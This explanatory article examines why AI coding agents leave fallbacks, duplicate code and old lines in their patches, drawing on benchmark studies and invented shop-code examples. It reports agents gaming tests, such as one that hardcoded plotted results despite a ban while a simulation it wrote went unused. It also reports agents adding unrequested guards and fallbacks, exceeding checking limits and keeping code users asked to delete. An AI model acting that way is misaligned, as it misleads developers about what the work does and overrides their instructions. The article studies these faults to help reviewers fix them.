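# Why AI coding agents accumulate dead fallbacks and leftover code, and how developers remove them

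## What a coding agent does and what it leaves behind

A coding agent is a language model that reads a repository (a software project's folder of files), edits its files, and runs commands and tests in a loop until it judges the task done. Developers who use coding agents often report that a change works but adds branches for failures nobody asked the agent to handle, and leaves in place the code it should have replaced. Leftover code is code that stays after a change although the intended behaviour no longer needs it, whether or not it can still run. Because the software passes its tests, the leftover code tends to stay, and later changes build on it.

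### The agent's loop

Willison writes in *What is agentic engineering?* that an agent runs "tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The tools are ordinary operations such as opening a file, searching the repository, replacing some lines, or running a command. A language model on its own can only produce text, so a program called the harness turns some of that text into actions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The harness sends the model the user's request, instructions, and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a request to use a tool or a message to the user, which ends the loop. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

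Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example from Claude Code, the company's own agent. A user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for `auth.ts`. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and the tests, edits the file, and runs the tests again. All three pass, so the agent reports this in one sentence and the session ends. If a test had still failed, the agent could have edited the file again.

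The model normally determines when to stop. If the user sets an explicit goal, a second model checks whether it has been met each time the agent tries to finish. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* recommends unambiguous criteria for these goals, such as the number of tests passed. In both cases, the agent can stop with the old code still in place unless the user made removing it part of the task.

Tests are also used earlier, in training the model behind the agent. A model first learns from a very large body of general text. Its makers then put it through post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, that check can be a set of tests. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, described reinforcement learning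 from automatic checks as the major new training stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). A reward for passing tests is one suspected cause of leftover code.

### What passing the tests shows

A coding agent produces a patch, the set of lines that a change adds to and deletes from a codebase. Some good patches only add lines and others only delete them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an example of each. Developers of Django, a web framework, stopped a pointless database query at login by adding two lines. Developers of astropy, an astronomy library, stopped an unwanted data conversion by deleting seven lines.

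A test suite is a set of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If a patch passes, the code gave the expected results on those inputs. Passing doesn't show how the code handles other inputs, and it doesn't normally show whether half the patch is unnecessary.

Researchers use the same kind of check to compare agents. SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark behind much of the evidence on leftover code, contains 500 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. Each issue comes with tests that fail before the fix and should pass after it, plus regression tests that pass before the fix and should still pass afterward. The agent gets the issue text and the repository, but not these tests, and its patch counts as a success only if all of them pass. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) ran 18 models on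 the benchmark, and each solved between 64.0% and 89.4% of the tasks it attempted.

Those scores need careful interpretation. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Many of the tests rejected correct fixes. Every leading model it tested could also reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass.

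The tests in SWE-bench Verified rarely check whether old code is gone, as Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues point out in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (2026). A patch that leaves the old code in place can therefore earn the same score as one that removes it.

Software maintainers apply a wider standard. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 agent patches without being told whether a person or a model wrote them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure is adjusted for the reviewers' strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had actually merged. Their objections ranged from verbose code to features that did not work, so leftover code can explain only some of the rejections. The agents dated from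 mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their patches after criticism, as human contributors normally would.

### One change, written two ways

An invented example makes the problem easier to see. An online shop keeps its prices in a file, `prices.csv`, and a function named `get_price` looks them up there. The shop has now set up a price service, a separate program that answers price requests over the network. The task is to make `get_price` use the service and to retire the file reader. The agent writes this:

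```python
import csv
import price_service

def read_price_file(sku):
    with open("prices.csv", newline="") as f:
        for row in csv.DictReader(f):
            if row["sku"] == sku:
                return float(row["price"])
    raise KeyError(sku)

def get_price(sku):
    try:
        return price_service.fetch(sku)
    except Exception:
        try:
            return read_price_file(sku)
        except Exception:
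            return 0.0
```

The `sku` is the shop's code for an item. Python runs the lines under `try` first. If they raise an exception, which signals an error, Python runs the lines under `except`. `except Exception` catches nearly every kind of error. So the function requests a price from the service, reads the old file if that call fails, and returns a price of zero if reading the file also fails.

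The shop's tests replace the real service with a stand-in that returns 4.99 for one item, and they check that `get_price` returns 4.99. The agent correctly reports that the function now uses the price service and that all tests pass.

A developer who knew the purpose of the change would write this:

```python
import price_service

def get_price(sku):
    return price_service.fetch(sku)
```

The file reader is gone. When the service fails, the error surfaces, meaning it reaches the code that called `get_price`. On a checkout page, that code might try again, show that the price is unavailable, or stop the order. This version passes the same tests.

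The two versions differ only when something breaks. If the shop's password for the price service expires, the developer's version fails at once on the checkout page, and somebody fixes the password. The agent's version shows no error and takes every price from a file that nobody updates any more. If a colleague later deletes `prices.csv`, thinking it is unused, the shop will charge nothing for its goods the next time the service fails.

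### Four things that complaints mix up

People who complain about "dead code" from agents may mean any of four things, and the right response depends on which one they mean.

Dead code is code that can no longer run or whose result is never used. If the agent had written the developer's short `get_price` but left an uncalled `read_price_file` above it, `read_price_file` would be dead code. It would waste the time of anyone reading the code, but it could not put a wrong price on the page.

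In the agent's actual patch, the file reader can still run as a fallback, a second code path used when the first one fails or does not apply. Ebrahimi's group calls patches that keep the old code and route around it "Guard-and-Go". Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* distinguishes a fallback, which uses a different mechanism to get the same result, from a retry, which repeats the same action, and a failover, which repeats it against another copy of the same system. Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks, because they are hard to test and run so rarely that a bug can go unnoticed for years.

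They learned this from an outage in about 2001. Amazon's website read shipping speeds from a cache, a fast temporary store. If the cache failed, the web servers queried the main database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and the flood of requests locked up the database. The whole website went down, and warehouses around the world stopped. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds. Human engineers wrote that code, and it is structured much like the agent's `get_price`.

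A duplicate implementation is code that does the same job as existing code, with both in use. For example, the shop's checkout module might already have a function for querying the price service, but the agent writes a new one instead of calling it. Both return correct prices at first, but problems start when someone adds currency conversion to one without knowing about the other. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* quotes Karpathy complaining of "a lot of copy-paste" in agents' code.

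Justified error handling can look much like a fallback. It sits at a system boundary, where the program takes in something it does not control, such as text from a user or a reply from an outside service, and where failures are normal. Anthropic's *Anti-Overengineering Prompt*, guidance for its Claude Opus 4.5 model, rules out error handling and fallbacks for situations that cannot occur and limits data checks to these boundaries.

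`get_price` calls an outside service, so some error handling may well be right. The function could catch a timeout, retry once, and then raise an error that names the item. The agent's version catches every error, including programming mistakes, and returns a price that may be wrong. However, the code alone doesn't show whether the fallback to the old file was intended. If the shop had asked to keep that file as a backup for the first month, the file reader would belong there, and only the `0.0` would be a problem.

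Counts of dead code miss most of the excess code in agent patches. Goel and colleagues took 6,728 agent patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, undid each block of changed lines separately, and reran the tests. On average, 11% of the blocks in a patch could be undone this way with the tests still passing. They then tried further inputs on most of these blocks, and 89% of the blocks they tried changed what the program did, for example by raising or swallowing an exception. The rest were guards with no effect or checks that repeated earlier ones. Some of the blocks that changed behavior may be useful code that the tests happen to miss, so Goel and colleagues treat the 11% as an upper limit on the true excess.

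### How the complaint became common

Much of the current vocabulary comes from notes that Karpathy posted in January 2026. In October 2025, he had said of coding agents that "they just don't work". By December, agents were doing about 80% of his coding, up from 20% in November, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*.

Karpathy's notes, discussed in a Hacker News thread (bigwheels, 2026), said that agents still made unchecked assumptions, overcomplicated their code, bloated its abstractions (the layers meant to hide detail) and did not clean up dead code. An agent might build something brittle in 1,000 lines, then cut it to 100 as soon as Karpathy suggested a simpler way. Agents also sometimes deleted comments and code unrelated to the task. A few simple attempts to prevent these problems with written instructions had not worked. Karpathy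 still called the agents a "net huge improvement" and found it hard to imagine returning to manual coding.

These were one programmer's impressions. Within days, the engineer Addy Osmani, writing as addyo, expanded the list in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* and added that "old implementations linger". The essay also quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who was more hopeful and expected models to get better at both writing clean code and repairing existing code.

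The measurements from November 2026 partly support Cherny. Of the 18 models that Goel and colleagues studied, 11 left less unneeded code on SWE-bench Verified than the human developers had, and three left more. But the developers came out 4.5 percentage points ahead when the researchers also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, a rule that naturally favours developers. The benchmark's fixes are also short. The human patches that METR sampled averaged about 17 changed lines, while Karpathy was complaining about constructions of a thousand lines.

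## Recognising leftover code in an agent's patch

A fallback can keep a program running after the part the developer cares about has failed. Goedecke's *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks* gives the example of asking Codex to build a system that groups a wiki's pages by topic. The Louvain method, an algorithm that finds clusters of closely linked items in a network, suits this job. But an agent will usually also write a simpler method to use if Louvain fails, such as grouping the pages alphabetically. The wiki shows groups either way, and the developer may not know which code produced them.

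In September 2025, Goedecke, a staff software engineer, described a pattern of fallbacks in code written by Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. For example, an app that calls a language model returns a canned reply when the call fails. A program that collects data from an outside service fills the gaps with placeholder data. A spam detector built on a new technique falls back to a basic keyword check.

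In a production app, a developer can remove these fallbacks before submitting the patch. They are more likely to go unnoticed in prototypes, because people trying out an idea tend to run the code and look at the results without reading it line by line. Suppose a new spam detector is right about 95% of the messages it handles but crashes on 40% of all messages, and a keyword check that is right 80% of the time takes over whenever it crashes. The benchmark score is then 89% (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 80), and nobody learns of the crashes. If the detector crashes on every message, the score is 80%, and the developer may abandon a good idea without having tested it.

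Substitute code can run even when nothing has failed. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the computed results of 30 physics papers. In one task, the agent wrote what looked like a complete simulation of a quantum system, but the plotting scripts never used it. Instead, they plotted exponential decay formulas with hardcoded decay constants, although the instructions had explicitly forbidden hardcoded results. The output files had the right format, but several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude. A reviewer who searched that code for `except` would have missed the problem. The reliable method is to trace the output back to the code that computed it.

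### Old lines that survive the fix

Goedecke's examples are mostly new programs. In an existing codebase, a reviewer also has to look for old code that the change should have removed, which can be harder to spot because the patch doesn't touch it.

Take another invented function from the online shop. Item codes end in a number, as in `MUG-017`, and `product_name` should return the part before the number. It cuts the code at the first hyphen, so `T-SHIRT-042` comes out as `T`. A developer would cut at the last hyphen instead. In a diff, the usual display of a patch, a minus sign marks a deleted line and a plus sign an added one:

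```diff
 def product_name(sku):
-    return sku.split("-")[0]
+    return sku.rsplit("-", 1)[0]
```

An agent might write this:

```diff
 def product_name(sku):
+    if sku.count("-") > 1:
+        return sku.rsplit("-", 1)[0]
     return sku.split("-")[0]
```

The two versions return the same name for every item code, so no test of the function's results would pass on one and fail on the other. In the agent's version, the old line still runs for `MUG-017` and returns the right name, but the new line would too. The condition and the old line are therefore unnecessary, and the next person to edit the function has to work that out.

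Ebrahimi and colleagues measured how often models leave such lines behind. They took patches that teams had submitted to SWE-bench Verified between July and November 2025 using five models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM-4.6, Kimi K2 and Salesforce SAGE). All five had run in versions of the same harness, OpenHands, so differences in tooling are less likely to explain the results. The researchers compared each patch with the developer's patch for the same issue. They counted a line as a deletion only if the developer removed it from a non-test Python file and did not put it back elsewhere in the same function, class or module. Of the benchmark's 500 tasks, 377 had at least one such deletion. The researchers kept the 197 that all five models solved and the 57 that all five failed, and set aside the other 123.

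Their main measure is deletion recall, the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made:

deletion recall = |G ∩ M| / |G|

G is the set of lines the developer deleted, M is the set the model deleted, and G ∩ M is the set both deleted. For `product_name`, G contains one line and the agent left it in place, so recall is zero. The researchers averaged the recall scores from each task, so a one-line deletion counts as much as a twenty-line one. If a model makes the only deletion in one task (100%) and 5 of the 20 deletions in another (25%), its mean recall is 62.5%, though it made only 6 of the 21 deletions overall (29%).

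On the 197 tasks that every model solved, mean recall (the share of the developer's deletions that the model also made) ranged from 65.2% for Kimi K2 to 71.7% for Opus 4.5. The misses were concentrated in a minority of tasks. Each model made all of the developer's deletions in at least half of the tasks. In its worst quarter of tasks, each model made at most 20% to 39% of them, depending on the model.

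Failing to find the right code explains only part of the gap. Across all the deletions in the 197 tasks, the models edited the right file for 92.5% to 94.4%. They changed something in the same function, class or module for 68.1% to 74.4%, but removed the exact line for only 44.6% to 51.6%. That last range is lower than mean recall because pooling the deletions gives more weight to tasks with many of them, where the models evidently did worse. Changes that ought to remove a lot of code therefore deserve the closest reading.

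For about a quarter of the deletions, the model had edited the surrounding function, class or module but left the line there. Diff viewers normally show only a few unchanged lines around each edit, so a reviewer should open the whole function to look for leftover code.

A missed deletion isn't always a mistake, because the developer's patch is only one of several valid repairs. In an average solved task, between 66.2% and 74.3% of a model's deletions matched the developer's, and the rest removed lines the developer had kept. Some of the gap must come from models fixing the issue differently. On the 57 tasks that all the models failed, recall of the developer's deletions fell to between 19.8% and 30.4%, but those tasks may have been harder, so the drop does not show that missing deletions caused the failures. The patches are also about a year old, though four newer models still kept the old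 code in a third of their passing patches when the researchers added removal tests to 34 tasks.

### Guard-and-Go and its ten forms

Ebrahimi and colleagues had a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, sort 2,358 of the five models' patches, both passing and failing, into three groups. Patches in the largest group removed or replaced most of the code that the developer had removed. Patches in the second group, called Guard-and-Go, kept that code and worked around it, as the agent did in `product_name`. The rest fixed the issue somewhere else. Of the 1,703 patches that passed the tests, 494 (29.0%) were Guard-and-Go.

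The researchers then divided Guard-and-Go patches into ten forms by how the new code avoids the old. The shares below are out of the 550 patches, passing and failing, that the model could assign to a form.

| Form | Share | What the patch does |
|---|---|---|
| Retained Path as Live Fallback | 40.2% | Handles the reported case in a new branch and sends every other input through the old code |
| Special-Case Carve-Out Bypass | 17.3% | Adds a branch, or loosens a condition, for one kind of input and leaves the general mechanism alone |
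| Missing-Element Existence Bypass | 10.9% | Checks whether something the old code needs exists, and returns a default if it doesn't |
| Failure-Site Symptom Patch | 9.3% | Suppresses the problem where it appears and leaves the code that causes it |
| Exception Capture Bypass | 7.8% | Catches errors from the old code and returns a default |
| Missing-Functionality Injection | 6.4% | Adds logic or parameters for the reported case where the developer restructured the code |
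| Post-Hoc Output Correction | 3.6% | Lets the old code compute a wrong result, then corrects it |
| Upstream Reroute Around Retained Branch | 1.8% | Sends the problem inputs elsewhere, so that the old branch can no longer run |
| Parallel Duplicate-Path Retention | 1.5% | Keeps code that the developer merged, and adds another path that can do the same job |
| Value-Compatibility Shim | 1.3% | Brings back an old constant or decoding rule for a specific input |

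The agent's `product_name` has the commonest form, with the old line as the default below a new condition. A special-case carve-out would look like this:

```python
def product_name(sku):
    if sku.startswith("T-SHIRT-"):
        return "T-SHIRT"
    return sku.split("-")[0]
```

This version passes a test that uses the T-shirt from the bug report, but it fails when the shop sells a `V-NECK-007`. Carve-outs in the study passed the benchmark's tests 52.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for live fallbacks.

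One patch can contain several forms of leftover code. In the agent's `get_price`, for example, the file reader is a live fallback and the inner `try` is an exception capture.

Only 10 of the 550 patches (1.8%) left the old branch as dead code that can never run, so a tool that searches for unreachable code would find little of the leftover code. Any input that the new condition fails to catch still goes through the old code, along with any bugs it had.

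The exact shares are less certain than the overall pattern. MiniMax-M2.7 also assigned the forms, and it left 134 of the 684 Guard-and-Go patches without one. Nearly all of those 134 had passed the tests, so about a quarter of the passing Guard-and-Go patches have no form. One of the researchers checked 50 of the labels, five for each form, and found that the lines the model had quoted fitted the definitions. That check covered only the patches' structure, not their quality, so some of them may be good repairs.

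A patch's length is an unreliable sign of leftover code. Of all passing Guard-and-Go patches, 61.1% were longer than the developer's patch, and the median was 1.67 times its size. But the share that were longer was 97.8% for GLM-4.6 and only 33.0% for Opus 4.5, whose patches were more often shorter.

### New checks around code that worked

Agents also add defensive code that is unrelated to replacing old code. This is hard to measure on SWE-bench because nobody knows the smallest correct fix for each issue. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) avoided this problem by planting one or two small errors in each of 400 correct Python functions, so that the smallest fix was to undo them. The models had to correct one function at a time, without the tools or repository that a coding agent would have.

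In one of these tasks, a one-line change is enough. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and added 60 to check the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample the data. Both versions pass the same five tests.

Zhu and colleagues then had a model label the 530 passing repairs that differed most from the smallest fix, about 6% of all passing repairs from five leading models. Of the 530, 64.2% added broad validation, checks or fallbacks. Only 3.2% added backup resources or hardcoded data, the kind of substitute Goedecke complained about. Such substitutes are less likely in short, self-contained functions, so the low figure may not apply to apps that call outside services.

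A patch can differ greatly from the smallest fix and still be legitimate. When a person reviewed 100 of the heavily edited repairs, 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Real issues usually leave more room for alternatives than a planted error does, so some differences between an agent's patch and the fix a reviewer imagined are likely to be harmless.

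Whether a particular check is needed often depends on a fact that isn't in the diff. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair differ in one such fact. In one pair, the agent has to replace an old expression for counting the 1s in a binary number with Python's newer `bit_count()` method. In the first task, a fallback for older versions is unnecessary because the repository supports only Python 3.10 or later, where the method always exists. In the second, the same fallback is reasonable because the repository includes a note that a separate tool copies these files and still runs on Python 3.8.

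The eight models tested, which included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, responded little to this kind of fact. When the evidence ruled a failure out, they still guarded against it in 30.2% of runs on average, compared with 39.2% when the evidence was missing. These figures cover backups and extra checks as well as code in the patch. A guard in an agent's patch therefore gives a reviewer only weak evidence that the failure can happen, because the agent may well have written it whether or not it can.

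### Questions to ask of a guard or fallback

The first test is whether the failure that the code guards against can happen in this codebase. The unnecessary defences that Luo and colleagues collected from real coding sessions include checks for missing values that the program's own rules already exclude, and fallbacks for software versions that the project doesn't support. The outer `try` in `get_price` passes this test because a call to a network service can fail. The inner one handles a missing file or a missing item, which matter only because the agent kept the file reader.

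The reviewer next checks the task for instructions about the old path. Luo's group also found agents that kept a replaced path as a fallback, marked code as outdated when the user had asked for its deletion, or added a compatibility layer after the user had accepted that old uses would break. The shop asked to retire the file reader, so `read_price_file`, the `csv` import and the inner `try` should all go. If the request doesn't mention the old code, the reviewer has to ask the person who wrote the request.

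Other code may already handle the failure. If the `price_service` library retries failed calls, a second layer of retries in `get_price` only adds delay. If the checkout page can already show that a price is unavailable, `get_price` should let the error reach it. Similarly, an agent doesn't need to keep or comment out old code, such as the file reader, in case somebody wants it back, because version control still stores it after it is deleted.

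If a guard does belong in `get_price`, it should catch only the timeout and let every other error propagate, including the one from the expired password, which somebody needs to fix.

A fallback is suspect if the code that receives its result can't distinguish a substitute from the real value. In `get_price`, a current price, an old price from the file and the final `0.0` all reach the checkout page as ordinary numbers, and nothing records which path supplied them. Goedecke's alphabetical groups have the same defect. If the shop did want a backup price, the function would need to mark it as one, and logging each use would show how often customers were seeing it.

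Finally, a reviewer can check whether the second path has ever run. The shop's tests have never reached the file reader or the `0.0` because their mock price service never fails. Making the mock raise an error takes a minute and causes `get_price` to call the file reader. Renaming `prices.csv` as well makes it return `0.0`.

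## Why agents add code and do not remove it

Developers and researchers have proposed four main explanations: training rewards code for passing tests, edits from failed attempts stay in the patch, models tend to add code where they could remove it, and an agent starting a new session doesn't know why the existing code is there. Researchers have tested parts of the first three, but the fourth is still mostly conjecture. Several of these causes can contribute to the same patch.

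### Rewards for passing tests

Goedecke's best guess is that fallbacks are a side effect of reinforcement learning. Code with a fallback is more likely to succeed, so training would teach models to write fallbacks. Goedecke also says the agents' makers may simply ask for fallbacks in the hidden instructions they give the model.

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how the reward could have this effect. Suppose the main path of a model's solution passes the tests 80% of the time. The fallback runs the other 20% of the time, and its substitute answer passes in half of those cases. The pass rate is then:

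0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90

Some training methods score a group of attempts at the same task and make the above-average attempts more likely. Suppose half the attempts in a group have a fallback and pass 90% of the time, while the rest have none and pass 80% of the time. The attempts with the fallback are then on average 5 points above the group's pass rate of 85%. Over many tasks, this would train the agent to add fallbacks routinely.

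Deleting old code brings no such gain. Suppose the solution with the 90% pass rate still contains the old code. The tests don't check whether that code is gone, so deleting it doesn't raise the pass rate. But if something the tests need depends on the old code in 5% of cases, deleting it lowers the pass rate to 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95). A model trained only on this reward would get the most reward by leaving the old code in place.

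Like Goedecke, Karpathy (2025) suspected the rewards. He wrote in October that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", however unlikely, and jokingly asked people to sign a petition for better rewards. He was also guessing, because he did not know what the laboratories were doing during reinforcement learning.

Later that month, Cognition, the developer of the coding agent Devin, gave the same explanation when it announced its model SWE-1.5. *Introducing SWE-1.5*, by Teo, Jha and colleagues, says that when checks such as unit tests are the only reward, models write verbose code with too many try-catch blocks (`try` and `except` in Python). For SWE-1.5, Cognition also graded code against written quality criteria and had an agent try out product features in a browser. Cognition says the model writes fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks as a result. However, the announcement does not compare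 SWE-1.5 with the same model trained on tests alone, and it describes the training as relatively small.

Zhu and colleagues did run such a comparison, on a much smaller model. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to repair Python functions that contained between one and ten planted errors. The model made 16 attempts at each function. In one version of the training, the reward depended only on whether the repair passed the tests. In another, a passing repair earned:

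reward = 0.1 − excess edit

The excess edit is the share of the function's tokens (names, operators and other symbols) that the model changed, minus the share that the smallest fix changes. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a passing repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than that.

The researchers then tested both versions on types of error that were not in the training data. The model trained with the correctness reward fixed 73.5% of the functions, with an average excess of 0.189, while the one trained with the size penalty fixed 78.2%, with an average excess of 0.050. This second model also made smaller edits on real bugs in Java, a language not used in training. It changed 35.3 tokens on average, down from 51.9 before training, and its pass rate fell slightly, from 7.4% to 7.0%.

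This is good evidence that a reward can control how much unnecessary code a model writes, at least in single functions. It is weaker evidence that test rewards created the problem, because the model could have learned to write bulky repairs before reinforcement learning began. Karpathy has blamed that earlier stage for a related fault. In an interview quoted by Willison (2025), he said that models kept misunderstanding nanochat, a small project for training a chatbot, because they remembered too many typical ways of doing things from the internet. If typical code has a lot of broad error handling, models could have learned to copy it.

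Other researchers have built size penalties into training. When training models to repair programs, for example, *BoostAPR* (2026) lowers the reward as the edit grows, up to a fixed maximum penalty.

### When extra work does not affect the reward

A fallback improves the pass rate in the toy calculation only because the main path sometimes fails. Many guards cover failures that can't happen. Code passes the same tests with or without such a guard, so the reward neither encourages nor discourages adding one.

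*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies unnecessary actions, such as running a test again after it has passed. The paper defines a silent fork as a point in an agent's run where some of the possible next actions are unnecessary but all of them lead to the same outcome. For example, once the requested test has passed, the agent can submit its work, repeat the test or run the whole test suite, and succeed in each case.

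A short piece of algebra shows why a reward for success has no effect there. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the contribution of a situation *s* to the training update is:

Σₐ ∇π(a|s) · Q(s,a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the model takes action *a*, ∇ is the change in the model's parameters that would raise that probability, and Q(s,a) is the expected reward after the action. At a silent fork, Q is the same for every action, so it can move outside the sum, leaving the sum of ∇π(a|s) over all actions. The probabilities always add up to 1, so these terms cancel and the fork's contribution is zero.

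The success rates fit this account. Over 12 rounds of training a 4-billion-parameter model, 97.8% of runs with unnecessary defensive actions succeeded, compared with 96.5% of other runs. The researchers also tested four models from late 2026: GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. When the instructions did not say how much checking to do, the models checked more than the task needed in 64.0% to 97.9% of runs, depending on the model. At least 98.8% of those runs still succeeded. When the instructions set a limit, the models exceeded it in 2.6% to 21.4% of runs.

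These results are about actions, and most of the unnecessary actions left the repository unchanged. Applying the results to code is an inference, but the algebra would be the same for a guard that never runs or for old code that no test checks. So the reward explanation works best for fallbacks that rescue a failing main path. It can also explain why training doesn't remove harmless extra code, but something else must cause models to write that code in the first place.

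Adding a penalty to the reward doesn't always help. Luo and colleagues tried rewarding only the runs that succeeded without any unnecessary action, and after 12 rounds the model's behaviour had not improved. This failed because long runs almost always contain at least one such action. If each run passed through ten silent forks and the model chose well 70% of the time at each, only 2.8% of runs (0.7¹⁰) would earn the reward. In about four out of five groups of eight attempts, none would earn it. The training method learns from differences in reward within a group, so it would learn nothing from those groups. In the actual experiment, 71% of the groups without a stated limit had identical rewards.

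Zhu's group used a penalty that rose gradually with the size of a single edit, which may be why it worked better. Luo and colleagues got a smaller improvement by training the model on pairs of actions from the same point in a run, one necessary and one not. On tasks without a stated limit, the training reduced the share of runs with too much checking from 70.3% to 58.9%.

### Edits left over from failed attempts

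Agents rarely find a fix on the first try. Each new attempt edits the files as the last one left them, so code from a wrong guess stays in the patch unless the agent removes it. Once the tests pass, nothing prompts the agent to clean up.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis et al., 2026) traces this in an agent's repair of a memory leak in the Linux kernel. After three rounds of editing and testing, the agent's final patch changed 21 lines in five places. The researchers removed the edits from the first two rounds, then two of the three edits from the last round, and the fix still worked. The remaining three lines matched the developer's own fix. In the mathematics library SymPy, an agent's patch touched three files although changing a single line was enough.

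The researchers call these leftovers CodeSlop, meaning edits that the agent made while searching for a solution and that can be removed without changing what the patch achieves. In the kernel example, 18 of the 21 lines are CodeSlop.

Of the proposed causes, this one has the most direct evidence, because the researchers removed the edits and checked that the repair still worked. This shortened patches by roughly 18% to 33% across several agents. It is less certain why the agents don't remove the edits themselves. Mathai and colleagues say that agents have no incentive to, but lack of skill also seems to play a part. When the researchers asked agents to minimise their own patches, the result was broken or longer than the original in 3.8% to 44.9% of cases, depending on the setup.

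Failed attempts explain leftover lines that the agent wrote itself, but not the old line in `product_name`, which was there before the agent started.

### A preference for adding

People also tend to add when they could remove. Adams and colleagues showed this in 2021 with tasks such as stabilising a Lego structure, improving a miniature golf course and making a grid symmetrical. Participants often added something even when removing something would have taken fewer steps. This tendency was stronger when they were asked to improve a design than when they were asked to make it worse.

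English text has a similar skew toward addition. Winter and colleagues found in 2023 that words such as "add" and "more" are more common than "subtract" and "less" in a large collection of American English. Language models learn from such text, so they could have picked up a preference for adding from it.

*More is More* (Santagata and De Nobili, 2024) tested whether several language models add more often than they remove. One task was to turn "abb" into a palindrome by adding or removing one letter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a letter to make "abba", although removing the first letter works just as well. GPT-3.5 Turbo added a letter in 99.5% of its valid answers. Another task was to make two Lego towers, one of five bricks and one of four, the same height with as few pieces as possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always added a brick, and GPT-3.5 Turbo added one in 76.4% of its valid answers.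 But Llama 3.1 70B removed a brick 98.1% of the time, so the bias depends on the model and the task.

These results are weak evidence about coding agents. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks were word puzzles with equally good answers. The instructions also told each model to imagine being a regular person in a scientific study, so the models may have been imitating how people respond. Some models did prefer adding, but the experiments don't establish that this preference causes leftover code.

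### Changing code that already works

*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether coding agents leave working code alone. The study applied the developer's fix to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, then gave agents the original issue as if it were still open. The right response was to change nothing, except perhaps tests or documentation. Five models still edited the code in 35% to 65% of cases.

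The wording of the task made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the agents correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Issue text only | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it or report that it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

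Telling Sonnet 4.6 that making no change was an acceptable result made it leave the code alone far more often than just asking it to reproduce the bug. It recognised that the bug was already fixed about as often with the reproduction instruction (79.5% of runs) as with the last instruction in the table (81.0%). More reasoning hardly helped. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of runs in which it correctly left the code alone went from 61.5% to 65.8%, a difference that could be chance.

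Gloaguen and colleagues call this an action bias and suspect that it comes from post-training, where most tasks require a change, but they did not test that explanation. Eagerness to edit is only part of the problem, because the agents also can't reliably tell working code from broken code. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 code with a faulty fix already applied, it wrongly made no change in 70.7% of cases. That rose to 81.3% when it had the option of reporting that the issue was gone.

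An action bias would help explain why agents add needless guards and duplicate code, because adding them makes it look as if the agent has done something. But it alone can't explain why agents add code when deleting some would also count as doing something. The explanation would also need a preference for adding or a reason to avoid deletion.

### No memory of why the code exists

Agents may avoid deleting old code because they don't know what it is for. A new session normally has the repository and the user's instructions, but not the conversations that led to the existing code. *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern*, on the blog Perhaps worth considering, describes agents adding a legacy fallback to support a feature that the developer built the day before and is now trying to replace.

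Chesterton's fence is the principle that nobody should remove something before finding out why it is there. A person can often remember the reason or ask a colleague. An agent that can't find the reason has to choose between deleting code that might matter and keeping it. If it keeps the code and works around it, the agent in the next session has even more code to preserve.

In the online shop, for instance, an agent might add the fallback that reads `prices.csv`, though nobody wanted it. In the next session, the developer asks another agent to remove unused scheduled jobs. That agent finds a job that writes `prices.csv` but keeps the job because `get_price` can still read the file through the fallback.

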